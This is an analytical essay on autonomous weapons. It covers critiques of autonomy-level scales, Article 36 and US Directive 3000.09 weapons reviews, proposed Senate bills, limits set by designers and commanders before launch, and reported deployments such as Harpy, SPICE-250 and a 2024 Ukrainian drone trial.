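The Board thought that engineers had misread Sheridan. He had meant the levels to describe how a person and a computer were sharing the work at a given moment, but military planners treated them as stages of development, each a more advanced machine than the last. A real mission does not stay at one level, because many functions run at once, the division of labour differs from one to the next, and it can change within minutes. The Board also argued that focusing on levels drew designers' attention to the computer and away from the people working with it. The resulting systems were brittle, and armed forces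 had to add staff to compensate.

The Board's remaining argument, that talk of levels fed fears of unbounded autonomy, is weaker. The Board said that people supervise all systems to some degree and that none is fully autonomous, "just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers". That is true only if supervision includes what people do before launch. Nobody can supervise the original Harpy after launch, whereas a soldier who has doubts can radio headquarters. The Board also had an interest in calming such fears, since it believed that the Pentagon was using too little autonomy.

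The Board proposed replacing levels with three questions about each design: which people it serves, from a vehicle's pilot up to the mission commander; what it does in each phase of a mission; and what it gives up in performance, reliability, staffing and training. The second question is useful for weapons because it separates planning, when people can set limits on what the machine may do, from the later phases, when the machine works within those limits.

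The military lawyer Alan Schuller made a related objection at the 2016 Red Cross meeting. He called trying to separate autonomous from automated machines futile, because more automation does not always create a legal problem. His test was whether a particular combination of functions leaves people unable to predict reasonably well that the weapon will comply with IHL.

Levels still have practical uses. RoboticLab's *Autonomy levels* points out that regulators may want different rules for different levels, and that planners sometimes need to forecast how a system will perform. Experimenters need levels too. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) compared several levels in a control task, when researchers hoped that intermediate ones would keep operators involved and aware of what was happening. Part of the Board's criticism also does not apply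 to some scales. The scheme from 2000 grades functions separately, and ALFUS allows a system's level to change during a mission. The Board's case against grading each function at each phase is therefore much weaker than its strong case against giving a whole weapon one number.

No scale has won general acceptance for weapons. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, report that there is still no agreed standard or benchmark for deciding objectively whether a weapon is fully autonomous, although most of the literature treats autonomy as a spectrum. Their proposal starts from mission command, the practice of giving subordinates an aim and letting them work out how to achieve it. They consider whether machines can meet its principles, which include mutual trust, shared understanding and disciplined initiative. For several principles they answer "Yes and No", depending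 on the machine's role, which may well be right but does not produce a score.

### Harpy against a piloted drone

Harpy can be compared with an imaginary armed drone that takes off from a ship, plans its route around storms and other aircraft, and lands without help. The drone's pilot chooses every target and releases every missile.

Applied to the decision to attack, Sheridan and Verplank's scale puts Harpy at level 10 and the drone at level 1.

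Suppose an evaluator scores Harpy and the drone out of ten on the three ALFUS axes, which are human independence, mission complexity and environmental complexity. Harpy gets 9 for human independence, but its mission is simple and the open sky contains few obstacles. The drone scores lower for human independence because it needs its pilot for the attack, but higher on the other two axes because it does a wider range of work in busier surroundings.

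| | Human independence | Mission complexity | Environmental complexity | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 9 | 3 | 4 | 5.3 |
| Piloted drone | 5 | 7 | 7 | 6.3 |

The drone now scores as more autonomous than Harpy. Both the marks and the weights are debatable. Harpy scores higher again if human independence counts for more than about 47 per cent of the total and the evaluator splits the remaining weight equally between the two kinds of complexity. A government that wanted its weapon to look less autonomous could largely achieve this by choosing the weights.

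The reversal happens because averaging lets the drone's skill at landing on a ship offset its inability to attack by itself. Averaging makes sense for an engineer comparing what two machines can do, but not for a lawyer who wants to know which of them will choose whom to attack.

### What a single score leaves out

A score for autonomy in targeting, even a perfect one, would not measure how dangerous a weapon is. Roff gave the example of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which a Buk missile shot down over Ukraine in 2014. In a passage quoted in Popular Science's *Autonomous Weapons Are Already Here*, she suggested that the person who fired may have misread the radar and taken the airliner for a military transport. Homing, the ability to follow a target already identified, is among the oldest and most modest forms of autonomy, but here it may have guided the missile to an airliner that a person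 had misidentified.

A score also doesn't measure how much a weapon does between one human decision and the next. Harpy stays at level 10 whether its crew sends it over an empty desert for half an hour or over a crowded coast for nine hours, and whether its library holds one type of radar or fifty.

The number of attacks matters as well. Each Harpy can attack only once. A reusable drone with the same software and eight missiles would be at the same level, but one activation could lead to attacks in eight different places. Roff said in HuffPost's *Experts Weigh In On Autonomous Weapons* that a commander who fields a weapon able to go "from attack to attack without checking back" has handed the judgement about proportionality to a machine.

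Scoring weapons one at a time can miss autonomy that arises when they work together. At the Red Cross meeting, Roff described armed forces combining existing drones and loitering munitions, none of them an autonomous weapon by itself, into a group that shares information and finds targets across an area. The commander would choose the area without knowing which targets in it the group would destroy. Whether the group amounted to an autonomous weapon would depend on its members' abilities, how many there were, how large an area they could cover and how long they could operate.

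## How weapons reviews test autonomous systems

Governments use a weapons review to decide whether they may lawfully use a weapon, a question that no scale of autonomy settles. When software picks the targets, the lawyers who conduct the review depend heavily on engineers, because most of the facts they need come from tests.

### From a new weapon to a legal opinion

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review new weapons during both development and adoption, so a state that develops its own weapon should review it early, while the design is still cheap to change, and again before it enters service. A state that buys a finished weapon must also review it, even if the seller has already done so.

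It can be hard to tell when an autonomous weapon is new. *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017), a paper by the campaign organisation Article 36, gives the example of an armed drone under direct human control. If an air force connects it to a separate computer that decides what the drone attacks, the whole arrangement needs a review, even though the drone itself is unchanged. The treaty covers new means and methods of warfare as well as new weapons, which is broad enough to include such a change. A group of existing drones that starts sharing targets would need a review for the same reason.

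The reviewer then checks the weapon against the law. Some treaties ban particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, and general rules forbid weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or that nobody can direct at a specific military objective. Harpy's explosive warhead would raise few problems under the treaty bans or the rule on unnecessary suffering. Most of the review would concern whether Harpy can be directed at a specific military objective, and whether its users could follow the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. The table shows how the kinds of evidence that Article 36's paper recommends would apply to Harpy.

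| What the reviewer needs to know | What engineers and planners could supply |
|---|---|
| Which objects fit the target profile | The signature library, with recordings of civilian and friendly transmitters that resemble anything in it |
| How often the software confuses them | Test results at the confidence threshold the armed forces will use |
| What could make it worse | Trials with jamming, decoys and many radars transmitting at once |
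| Where and when an attack could happen | Navigation errors, maximum flight time, and what the weapon does if it finds nothing |
| What people will know and do | Operating procedures, training plans and any means of calling the weapon off |

Test results hold only for the threshold at which engineers obtained them. If an air force later lowers the threshold so that the weapon misses fewer radars, the weapon will also accept more signals from things that aren't on the list. A lawyer may not know to ask who can change the threshold, and Article 36 noted in an April 2016 briefing that the known review teams were small and consisted mostly of lawyers.

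Any conditions the reviewer attaches to an approval should limit the weapon to uses the evidence supports. For Harpy, the conditions might allow attacks only on radar types that no civilian operates, and only in areas where planners have recent intelligence about what is near the radars.

### Reviewing one function at a time

When lawyers review a rifle, they leave distinction, proportionality and precautions largely to the soldier who will fire it. In an autonomous weapon, software replaces some of that soldier's legal judgements. Damian Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders have therefore proposed reviewing such weapons function by function. The reviewer lists the functions the weapon performs itself, identifies each one that replaces a judgement the law would otherwise expect from a person, and tests it against the relevant rule.

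Harpy identifies a radar by matching its signal, a task a person would otherwise do, so a reviewer would hold the matching to the rules on distinction and target verification. Harpy also breaks off its attack when the radar stops transmitting, which is part of what the law requires of people who must call off an attack. But it has no function that weighs civilian harm against military advantage, so the reviewer would have to establish who does this weighing before launch and approve the weapon only on condition that they do it.

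The method's main strength is that it finds gaps like this. It works less well for functions that interact. A tracker that passes its own test may still follow a target that was identified too hastily. The method also assumes that software may take over a legal judgement if it performs well enough. The NGO Article 36 would dispute that, because it holds that IHL places its duties on people and that autonomy in the critical functions erodes their role.

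### Weapons that change after approval

An approval covers only the weapon that the reviewers examined. Under the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, a modified autonomous weapon can require a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially. Loading the signature of one more military radar the night before a mission would probably not be a substantial change, but adding ships' navigation radars almost certainly would be, since civilian vessels carry them too.

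Machine learning makes autonomous weapons much harder to test. If engineers train the software in a laboratory and then freeze it, reviewers can test each release as a new version. A weapon that keeps learning in the field may attack with software that nobody has tested.

Designers could restrict what the weapon can learn. For example, they might let it get better at tracking a moving radar but prevent it from adding anything to its library. Reviewers would then need evidence that the restriction holds in whatever conditions the weapon encounters, which is far harder to get than a good score on a fixed set of tests. Periodic reviews would leave gaps, because a weapon that updated itself daily would go through more than a thousand versions between reviews three years apart.

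According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for American legislators, any change in a system's operating state, including one caused by machine learning, would require new testing. Under the directive itself, which is a little less strict, the Pentagon's testing director decides what "appropriate and tailored" extra tests each new state needs, and the whole system must be retested only in some cases.

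The directive also requires engineers to show that they can quickly reprogram a weapon with new data to correct unwanted behaviour. This is sensible, but every correction makes some earlier test evidence out of date.

### What a clean test record proves

The engineer Missy Cummings argues for certifying weapons through testing instead of focusing on human control. Reviewers already rely on test results, but even a perfect test record supports a weaker conclusion than most people would expect.

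Suppose that a weapon has the same probability p of attacking the wrong thing in every trial, and that the trials are independent. Its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians find the failure rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring, and call it the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives:

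p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

After 300 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A weapon that fails once in every hundred attacks would still pass all 300 trials about one time in twenty. An air force that launched a thousand such weapons should expect about ten to hit the wrong thing.

Lowering the limit to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. One failure in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6 per cent, and testers would then need about 470 trials in all, with no second failure, to bring it back to 1 per cent.

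Three thousand independent trials are hard to arrange. Flying past the same radar 300 times on the same clear afternoon is closer to one trial than to 300, because software that gets it right once will probably do so every time. A complete trial of Harpy also destroys the weapon. Engineers can carry the seeker on an ordinary aircraft or feed it simulated signals, but then they have to show that the substitute behaves like the real weapon.

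The results also apply only to the conditions that the testers tried. Suppose 285 of the 300 trials took place over desert and 15 near towns. The overall limit is still 1 per cent for that mixture, but the 15 trials near towns are consistent with a failure rate there of up to about 18 per cent. With no trials near towns, the tests would provide no limit on the failure rate there. A reviewer who has only the total could easily miss the difference.

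The formula assumes a fixed failure rate, but an enemy can raise that rate by looking for conditions in which the weapon fails and reusing any decoy that works. The directive requires realistic testing against "adaptive adversaries", but testers can only try the tricks they think of.

The maximum acceptable failure rate is a policy choice, and the directive does not set one. It calls for reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting mission objectives, and it makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

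### Whether reviews examine human control

An ordinary weapons review determines only whether existing law prohibits a weapon's use. It does not measure autonomy or human control, so control affects the result only indirectly. For instance, the reviewer should reject a weapon that is so unpredictable that nobody can direct it at a military objective.

Some governments think existing weapons reviews are enough. They argue that the duty to review weapons already covers autonomous ones, and that reviewers can judge each design on its merits without waiting for diplomats to agree on a definition. One state described the procedure as "developed exactly for situations like the one we are now facing". In October 2017 the Netherlands argued that meaningful human control was a standard that already followed from existing law and practice, and gave this as a reason not to write a separate rule.

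In its 2017 paper, Article 36 proposed combining reviews with a new treaty obligation to ensure human control. Reviewers would have to consider, among other things, whether a commander could understand where and when force would be applied, and whether anyone could intervene after activation. They would weigh the answers together, so a weapon with a broad target profile might need a smaller search area and a shorter mission. Article 36 argued that without the obligation, reviewers would have no specific legal basis for requiring any of this.

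A reviewer applying existing law might well approve a weapon that performs very well in tests even if its users cannot foresee where it will strike, while a reviewer applying Article 36's proposal might reject it. The paper acknowledges that it draws no clear line between sufficient and insufficient control, so two honest reviewers applying the proposal could still disagree. But both would have to examine what the commander knows, which existing law does not clearly require.

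A more basic weakness is that few states are known to conduct reviews. In April 2016, the group Article 36 put the number with known procedures at fewer than thirty, although more than 170 states belonged to the Protocol. The number may well be higher now. States have no duty to publish their reviews, and no international body checks them. During the 2015 talks on autonomous weapons, six states gave short outlines of their procedures. Some states consider human rights law in their reviews and others do not, so the same weapon could pass in one country and fail in another.

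Article 36 added that there was little evidence of a review ever stopping a problematic weapon. A government that rejected a design would probably keep quiet about it, so this lack of evidence counts for less against reviews than it seems to. The secrecy makes it equally hard for supporters to show that existing reviews work.

### The second American review

The United States has not joined Additional Protocol I, but its own rules require legal reviews of weapons. Directive 3000.09 adds a second review, by senior officials, for most autonomous weapons. The directive doesn't ban any weapons and only determines which ones need this second review, though Lawfare reports a widespread belief, even inside the Pentagon, that it bans some.

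Three officials must approve a weapon before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The same group must also approve fielding it, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. Each time, they verify seven points, one of which is the legal review.

Before development, the officials look mainly at the design and the plans. The design must allow appropriate levels of human judgement, and the weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that its users intend. If it can't, it must stop or request input from an operator. Before fielding, the officials check that the weapon has been tested under realistic conditions, that training helps operators and commanders understand its limitations, and that there is a system to detect changes in its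 surroundings or data.

This comes much closer to reviewing human control than the Protocol does, but "appropriate" has no fixed meaning. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2018 government paper according to which the right level of human judgement can differ between weapons, and even between functions of one weapon. It also explains that human judgement does not require manual control, because people can exercise it by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. By that standard, the original Harpy might well pass.

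Four groups of weapons are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which their users intend them to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and fire only at materiel;
- operator-supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again firing only at materiel;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as jamming.

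Weapons exempt from the senior review still need ordinary testing and legal review. A commander would need the senior officials' approval before using a ship's exempt gun against people. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review for any weapon in cases of "urgent military need", but the directive's separate requirement for a legal review would still apply.

The analyst Paul Scharre told Breaking Defense (2023) that the 2012 version of the directive required senior approval without explaining how to get it. The 2023 version set out the procedure. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the Pentagon was serious about having a process, but called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

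According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, the Pentagon has said little publicly about how it has applied the directive to specific weapons. By law, however, it must tell the defence committees about changes to the directive within 30 days, report annually until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, and notify Congress of any waiver.

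Officials must also check that weapons using AI are consistent with the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI, which is unfinished. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reported that an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, found 29 of the plan's 64 tasks incomplete in April 2026. The audit also found that the office responsible had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February. According to Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, officials acknowledged that AI weapons and other projects did not always follow the guidelines closely. An incomplete plan is a poor standard for a review, though none of this shows that anyone approved an unsafe weapon.

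### The order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that.

The memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but does not order a weaker review. It also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. An AI weapon with no radio link after launch would seem to fail that test. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, which reviewers would presumably need, but the new directive was due a month earlier.

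A week later, Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a hurried update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that an adversary might trick a badly tested weapon into causing such an incident so that the host country would restrict American bases or overflights. He asked how the Pentagon would guard against this, whether it had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether the group developing such weapons had staff working on civilian harm. He had no draft to criticise, so he was objecting to what the revision might do. But his point about adversaries is a good reason not to shorten testing, because a clean record proves little about tricks that nobody has tried.

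On 24 July, Tan still treated the update as forthcoming. Searches of news up to 2 December, three months after the deadline, found no revised directive. The Pentagon may have issued one without publicity, since the law requires it to inform the committees but not the public.

### Two bills in the Senate

The Pentagon or the president can change a directive at any time. Two bills would put much of the review into law. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, on 8 June, three days after the president signed the memorandum. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed proposed the other, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*.

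| | Directive 3000.09 | HALO Act | Coons–Reed bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves fielding | Two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman | The same three | One under secretary, after consulting the Vice Chairman |
| How long approval lasts | No fixed period | No fixed period | Three years |
| Waiver | Deputy Secretary may waive the senior review | None for urgent need | Under secretary may temporarily waive the updated legal review |

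The Coons–Reed bill would make it official policy to maximise the use of autonomy and AI while maintaining continuous human oversight. It sorts autonomous weapons into two "levels of human judgment", but the levels describe how dangerous a weapon would be if it failed, and neither specifies what a person must do.

The bill also exempts a weapon that nobody continuously monitors from its oversight rules if the Secretary of Defense reviews it and finds it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, and no defence committee in Congress objects within 30 days. In effect, test results could replace supervision. Testers would need about 3,700 trials of each weapon to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that one with a 0.5 per cent failure rate is more reliable than one with a 1 per cent rate, using a one-sided test at the usual 5 per cent level.

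The HALO Act instead requires both built-in limits and a commander's final judgement. It applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to generate, rank, recommend or engage targets. Each weapon must have limits on its actions, targets, area, time and context, and may not widen them without explicit human authorisation. If it cannot complete an attack within those limits, it must stop until an operator and a commander have reassessed the situation.

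The Secretary must also ensure that a "designated commander" is accountable for each "engagement or class of engagements". The commander must exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force".

The words "class of engagements" seem to let a commander exercise final judgement over a whole class, in which case approving the library, the search area and the hours of flight before launch might be enough. If the commander had to judge every attack separately, no weapon that picks its own targets could comply, and the bill's detailed rules for such weapons would be largely pointless. The broader reading does, however, make the commander's "ultimate" control sound stronger than it is.

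Some of the drafting is odd. The designated commander is the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. Taken literally, that could be an officer on another continent who doesn't know about the attack. A weapon must also obtain the commander's review before it does anything unlawful or likely to hit something unintended. But if a weapon could reliably recognise those situations, most of the problem would already be solved, and no commander could lawfully approve an unlawful attack.

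The exemptions resemble the directive's, with some differences. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from review only if it cannot work autonomously, whereas the directive's exemption depends on what the weapon's users intend. Defensive weapons that would otherwise be exempt need a review if they cover densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure. A separate exception covers defences that must react too fast for individual approval, provided that death or serious injury is not a foreseeable result. This exception lists "unmanned aircraft systems" in a way that could exempt drones themselves, though the drafters probably meant defences against drones.

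If a weapon already in use did not comply, the Secretary would have to stop using it, but the required repair plan may include a justification for continuing to use it.

The bill would also make the test most directly concerned with human control optional. Testers "may" examine whether operators have enough time to exercise judgement and can reject a recommendation.

The bill requires real-time or near-real-time feedback to operators and procedures for shutting down every function. A weapon that worked like the original Harpy and used AI would probably not meet these requirements, since nobody could monitor or recall it after launch. But the bill also has a rule for lost radio links: an uncrewed weapon that loses contact must not attack targets, or types of target, that an authorised operator has not already selected. This wording appears to let the weapon keep searching for and attacking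 a type of radar that an operator chose before launch, in which case the limits set in advance would be the only control left.

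## Limits that designers and commanders set before launch

A weapon with no radio link can stay within a limit only if its sensors, clock or software can measure what the limit depends on. People can restrict it to attacks inside a given rectangle, for example, but they can't yet restrict it to lawful attacks. So before launch they have to express what they want as signals, coordinates, minutes and counts, which can't capture everything they meant.

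Engineers fix designer-set limits when they build or program the weapon, and its user in the field cannot change them. A commander or operator sets mission limits for a single use, before activation. Armed forces need some such limits whatever diplomats decide because, as Boulanin and colleagues concluded, it would be unlawful to use an autonomous weapon whose operation and effects nobody could limit as IHL requires. In *A structure for regulating ‘autonomy’ in weapons systems*, Moyes (2019) proposed building new rules around such limits, covering how the system works and which parameters people must understand and manage. One advantage is that governments would not have to agree first on what "autonomy" or "human control" means.

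### What the weapon may attack

The target profile is the most basic limit. Engineers decide what kind of profile is possible, since a seeker that detects only radar emissions cannot use a picture of a truck. Designers or users may then fill in the entries, and a commander may be able to switch some of them off for a particular mission. A narrow profile prevents attacks on anything that looks different enough to the sensor. For example, a ferry is fairly safe from Harpy if the weapon's library contains no ships' navigation radars. But the profile cannot protect an object that matches it but should not be attacked, such as an enemy radar that friendly troops have just captured. It also cannot make the weapon recognize things it has no entry for, such as a hospital next to the target.

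Designers may fix the confidence threshold, or set a minimum and let commanders raise it. A high threshold prevents attacks on poor matches. Sari (2026) argues in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a weapon which holds fire below its threshold is applying the legal presumption that a doubtful target is civilian. On this view, the test is whether a reasonable commander would accept the threshold that people chose.

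A confidence threshold screens out only objects that the recognition software scores low. The software can also give a high score to an object it has misidentified, especially one unlike anything its makers tested it on, and no threshold helps with that error. A score of 95 per cent also does not mean there is a 95 per cent chance that the object is a real target. Engineers have to check how often such scores turn out to be right, and that rate changes with the number of real targets in the area.

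### Where, for how long and how often

Commanders normally draw the search area, and designers may add a maximum range or permanent zones in which the weapon will never attack. A boundary keeps the weapon away from places the commander knows to be full of civilians, provided the weapon calculates its position correctly. If an enemy feeds it false satellite-navigation signals, it may operate outside the boundary while registering its position as inside. Designers also have to decide whether the boundary applies to the weapon or to the target, because a drone just inside the line can detect and hit a truck just outside it. A boundary also can't stop people from walking into the area after launch.

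A time limit partly addresses that last difficulty. Fuel or battery life sets the longest possible search, and a commander can choose a shorter one so that the weapon stops before the information behind the mission is badly out of date. How quickly the information becomes outdated depends on the place. Traffic on the open sea may change little during a nine-hour search, but a column of refugees can reach a crossroads ten minutes after launch.

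Some weapons are built in a way that limits how many attacks they can make. Harpy, for example, can make only one. A reusable drone with eight missiles needs a software limit, which either the designer or the commander could set to two. This cap would not prevent a first mistaken attack, but the drone could repeat the mistake only once instead of seven times. Caps are harder to apply to groups. Twenty drones capped at one attack each can still make twenty attacks, and a joint cap of five works only if the drones can exchange data about the attacks they have made.

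### When the weapon must stop, and what it may not change

Self-deactivation means that the weapon disarms itself or breaks off its attack when some condition occurs, such as the end of the search time or the loss of its navigation signal. Designers choose most of these conditions. Harpy, for example, aborts its attack when a radar goes silent. Such rules also have military drawbacks, because a radar crew can save itself by switching off the radar, although a silent radar is not much use to the enemy. Designers must also decide what the weapon does next, since one that destroys itself when its time runs out could drop burning wreckage on a village.

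Sari describes a more ambitious version, in which the weapon disengages as soon as it detects a risk to civilians or their property. It would never have to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, a judgement that almost everyone thinks current software cannot make. But it would disengage often, because there is probably some civilian object, such as a fence or a parked car, near most targets outside a desert. The weapon would also have to recognise the risk, so a family in a cellar would get no protection.

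The remaining limit bars the weapon from changing its own parameters. Only the designer can impose it, by locking the profile, the threshold and the rules for using them. This prevents a weapon that learns in the field from gradually accepting targets that nobody approved. However, if an enemy repaints its vehicles or buys new radars, the locked profile may become useless or, worse, misleading.

Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes American efforts at "compliance by design", which means embedding legal and operational constraints in a system from the start. These constraints don't restrain the people who later update the system, so they last only as long as the updates preserve them. The article points out that a software update or a new sensor can greatly expand what a weapon does within a week of delivery, and that armed forces designed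 their procedures for hardware that stays the same for years.

The table shows the forms each limit can take. A given weapon may offer only some of them.

| Limit | Designer-set limit | Mission limit | Adjustable in flight, if there is a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target profile | Types of sensor; a locked library | Which entries to use | Remove a target type |
| Confidence threshold | A minimum | A stricter level | Raise it |
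| Geographic boundary | Maximum range; permanent no-attack zones | The search area | Shrink or move the area |
| Time limit | Fuel or battery; longest permitted search | Start and end times | End the search early |
| Cap on attacks | Number of warheads; highest permitted count | A lower count | Lower it again |
| Self-deactivation | Conditions that always disarm the weapon | Extra conditions for this mission | Order it to disarm |
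| Bar on changing its own parameters | Locked software | None | None |

The last column assumes that operators use the link to tighten limits. Unless designers have prevented it, a link that can shrink a search area can usually enlarge it too, so whoever controls the weapon after launch could loosen a limit that the commander thought was firm.

### The weapon matches a proxy

These limits share the weakness that the weapon identifies targets by a proxy, such as an emission or a shape, which may not match the facts that determine whether an attack is lawful. No seeker measures either of the two conditions that Additional Protocol I sets for an object to be a military objective: the object must make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

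Some proxies are much better than others. Harpy's is good because, as Sari notes, the hostile emission is the feature that defines the category people have approved. The shape of a vehicle is a poorer proxy, because a tank has the same outline after its crew has abandoned it or while the crew stands beside it with raised hands. The shape of a person is poorer still, because soldiers, farmers and medics all share it, as do soldiers too badly wounded to fight, whom nobody may lawfully attack.

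A mistake can come from the match or from the proxy. If the weapon takes a bus for an armoured vehicle, the match is wrong, and better sensors or a stricter threshold will make such errors rarer. But if it correctly recognises a tank whose crew is surrendering, the proxy is wrong, and raising the threshold to 99.9 per cent won't prevent the mistake. This second kind of mistake is easy to miss in test results, because testers usually score the software on whether it recognised a tank.

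Limits on area and time can help where the threshold can't, because they let a commander use facts that the weapon cannot sense. For example, a commander who knows that a unit plans to surrender at noon can end the search at eleven, and one who knows that a valley is empty of civilians can confine the weapon to it. These limits depend on the commander's forecasts, so they fail when a forecast is wrong. Sari similarly explains the Red Cross's proposed restrictions on target types, duration and area as the conditions under which anyone could realistically judge an attack in advance.

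### SPICE-250 and a larger share for the machine

The Israeli company Rafael makes the SPICE-250, a guided bomb with a camera-like sensor and a target-recognition mode. Before the strike, the mode's software learns what a type of target looks like through deep learning, a technique in which software works out from examples which features to look for. As the bomb approaches, it compares images from its sensor with what the software learned. It can then home in by itself or under human supervision.

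In normal use, an operator chooses the type of target and assigns a particular target to each bomb before release, so the bomb has little choice. According to Rafael's 2019 account, which Sari cites, the customer's policy and rules of engagement determine whether a bomb that cannot find its assigned target may attack something else. Rafael described automatic selection of a secondary target as a possible future upgrade. The same hardware could therefore operate under tight or loose limits, depending on the user's decision.

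Sari then imagines a much more autonomous weapon built on this technology. It searches an area for mobile air defences and self-propelled guns whose positions nobody knows at launch. People still approve these two target categories, construct the profiles, set the threshold and decide which category has priority. The weapon classifies what it finds, ranks the candidates, divides its attacks among them, tracks each chosen object and makes the final check before striking.

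The machine's share is larger here than in Harpy, partly because this weapon relies on features that its software learned from examples, whereas Harpy looks for a feature that people specified. The weapon's reliability depends on how closely the learned features correspond to the ones that matter in law. If most of the training pictures of self-propelled guns show them under camouflage nets, the software may learn to look for nets, and its makers might not notice until the weapon attacks a farmer's covered tractor. The weapon must also track its chosen object between detection and impact, whereas Harpy strikes as soon as it has confirmed the signal.

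Sari argues that if the system can adjust its own profiles or thresholds through learning, it becomes less clear whether it is applying a legal judgement that people made earlier or making a new one. That is the best argument for the bar on self-modification, and it applies even if the changes improve the weapon's average accuracy.

### What tighter limits buy, in an invented example

Suppose a weapon searches 200 square kilometres for a type of military truck. The area contains 10 civilian trucks that resemble it. The weapon examines each of them once and has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly matching each one. The expected number of false matches is

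10 × 0.02 = 0.2

and, if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18, or 18 per cent.

The area also contains four real targets, and the weapon has a 90 per cent chance of recognising each. The commander can halve the area, which leaves five civilian trucks and two real targets if both are evenly spread. Or the commander can set a stricter match threshold. Assume that this cuts the false-match rate to 0.5 per cent but also cuts the recognition rate to 70 per cent.

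| Choice | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one | Real targets recognised, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original limits | 0.2 | 18% | 3.6 of 4 |
| Half the area | 0.1 | 10% | 1.8 of 2 |
| Stricter threshold | 0.05 | 5% | 2.8 of 4 |
| Both | 0.025 | 2.5% | 1.4 of 2 |

The stricter threshold raises the average number of real targets the weapon misses in the area from 0.4 to 1.2. If those targets are air-defence launchers instead of trucks, each one missed may shoot down an aircraft the next day, so commanders will be under pressure to relax the threshold. Halving the area leaves even more targets unhit in this case, though the commander can send something else to the other half.

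Civilian trucks are seldom evenly spread. If all ten are in one village, excluding the village from the search area removes the whole risk of hitting them with almost no loss of military usefulness, while excluding an empty half of the area doesn't reduce the risk at all. Knowing where to draw the boundary therefore matters more than making the area small, and it takes local knowledge that a designer usually lacks.

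The errors may not be independent either. If the ten trucks are the same model and colour, the software may well treat them all alike. In the extreme case, there is a 98 per cent chance of no false matches and a 2 per cent chance of ten. The average is still 0.2 false matches, but a failure could kill the people in all ten trucks, so a cap on the number of attacks becomes the most valuable limit.

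A longer search also gives the weapon more opportunities to be wrong. If it circles and examines each truck three times, with an independent 2 per cent chance of error each time, the chance of at least one false match rises to about 45 per cent. The true figure would probably be lower, because repeated looks at the same truck are rarely fully independent.

Under the original limits, about one match in twenty is false. If the four real targets drive away before the weapon arrives, every match is false, even with the same threshold. The weapon's accuracy therefore depends partly on the commander's intelligence about where the targets will be.

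### Ukraine's 2024 trial

If the reports are true, a Ukrainian trial put fully autonomous drones into combat with very few known limits. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the drone maker Aero Center, described it at a London press event hosted by Ukraine's embassy, and New Scientist published his account on 10 June 2026. According to Sari's retelling in *Autonomous Lethal Drones*, ten quadcopters were programmed in mid-2024 to fly to the front near Bakhmut and use onboard AI to search for, identify and attack targets within a defined zone. The drones had no data link and sent back no video. Piloted drones sent to look afterwards found "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*.

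The zone is the only limit anyone has described. In *Autonomous Robots Confirmed to Have Killed Human Soldiers*, Wilkins quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying that "everything that will be found there in this particular area will be dead", which suggests that nobody restricted the drones to particular types of military target. The software must have had some target profile to distinguish targets from objects such as trees, but the published accounts don't describe it or give a confidence threshold or time limit. The batteries would have ended the search fairly soon anyway. If each drone could attack only once, the group could make at most ten attacks.

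It is also unclear who set these limits. Nobody has publicly said whether an engineer, a commander or a drone crew drew the zone, and Kokhanovskyy, the best-known source on the trial, may not be the designer. He claimed first-hand knowledge of the trial but said his present company took no part in it, according to a Hungarian account, PCWPlus' *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat*.

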